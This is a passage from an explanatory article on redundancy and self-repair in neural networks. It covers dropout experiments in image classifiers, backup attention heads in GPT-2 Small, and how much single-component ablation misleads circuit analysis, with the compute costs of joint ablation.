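*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) examined a larger network that classified photographs into 365 kinds of places. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 per cent. The researchers then trained a version with half of the units in that layer switched off at each step. In this version, removing any one unit from the layer did much less damage to individual classes, and far fewer of the layer's units matched a recognisable concept.

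This is some of the most direct evidence that training for robustness can make a network harder to understand, since it affected both interpreting units and removing them. But the effect did not extend to the whole network, because in the layer before, removing single units did more damage to individual classes than in the ordinary version. The network with dropout was also 2 per cent less accurate, and the number of recognisable units is only one measure of how understandable a layer is.

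*RED* (2021), a paper on compressing networks, used a more literal measure of redundancy. It reports retraining the image classifier ResNet-56 ten times at each of several rates of dropout on the last layer. Merging redundant units removed, on average, considerably more of the network's parameters with dropout than without it, although the results varied a lot between runs.

Together, these comparisons are good evidence that dropout increases redundancy. But none of them involved a language model, so they don't show how much dropout contributed to the backup heads in GPT-2 Small.

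### Redundancy as a by-product

Several explanations of self-repair don't require any training pressure to survive damage. The simplest is that the residual stream lets information bypass any layer. McGrath and colleagues cite earlier work in which image networks with residual connections behaved like ensembles of shallower networks, whose layers often did not depend on one another. This explains why removing a layer doesn't necessarily break the model, but not why another layer's contribution then grows.

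Rushing and Nanda suggest a more specific explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds an estimate of the answer, and each layer corrects some of the remaining error. Later heads have little to correct if an early head has already copied the right name, but if that head is missing, a later head corrects the error that remains. In support of this, they found that backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, without any ablation. The backups also began to copy names on the indirect object task when given the input that the name movers normally receive. But heads that perform some basic tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence, did not seem to have backups like these, so the hypothesis can't describe every part of the model.

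Suppression may also be useful in its own right. Wang and colleagues speculate that negative name movers prevent overconfidence, which would limit the penalty for wrong predictions during training. If so, weaker suppression after an ablation is a side effect of a mechanism that training favoured for improving accuracy. Normalisation is likewise a standard part of the architecture, and the repair it causes follows from simple arithmetic.

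McGrath and colleagues offer one explanation, which they call conjecture: training might occasionally break parts of a network by accident. This would act as a natural form of dropout and directly favour networks that keep working despite the damage. The explanation would need evidence that such breakage happens often enough to matter.

Most self-repair in language models currently seems more likely to be a by-product than a result of selection for robustness. Normalisation and weaker suppression account for a substantial part of it, and neither has to arise from such selection. Iterative inference plausibly explains the backup name movers, though the evidence for it is less direct. As with the motion detectors' spare gates, redundancy alone doesn't show that anything selected for it.

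### What single ablations miss

Single ablations can still be useful despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that someone looking for a circuit only has to decide whether each part belongs in it. A few parts are usually far more important than the rest, so they tend to stand out even when self-repair hides some of their effect. Parts of middling importance are more likely to be misclassified.

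The risk is greater when an auditor concludes that a behaviour depends on certain parts, or that removing them has disabled it. In GPT-2 Small, removing the name movers leaves almost 90 per cent of the margin, but a circuit without the backups would predict a different result. Gong and colleagues measured this error by comparing how the full model and a recovered circuit responded to losing the name movers. The responses differed by 0.47 when the circuit lacked the backups and by 0.24 after the researchers added the eight heads with the highest conditional scores, so testing parts jointly removed about half of the error.

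Checking for backups also takes little compute if the auditor knows where to start. Conditional co-ablation of all 1,024 heads in a Llama model with 8 billion weights took six minutes on one graphics processor, using 48 prompts. Comparing gradients should take far less compute. The auditor doesn't need to know all the primary heads, since a single name mover was enough to recover the backups in GPT-2 Small with a score of 0.94. Including irrelevant heads does more harm than leaving out primary ones. Adding four irrelevant heads to the three name movers lowered the score to 0.74.

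Without a starting point, the auditor has to test combinations of components. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), removing pairs of units from one layer of a small classifier revealed redundancy that removing single units had missed. The same search is much harder in a large model. At the speed Gong and colleagues report, testing every pair of heads in the Llama model would take about 26 hours, and testing every group of three would take about a year.

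Direct effects can often give a starting point without any search. The three name movers together add about 2.5 to the margin directly, so they stand out in the intact model even though removing them lowers the margin by only 0.28. This doesn't work for parts that act only through later layers, because they have no direct effect on the answer.
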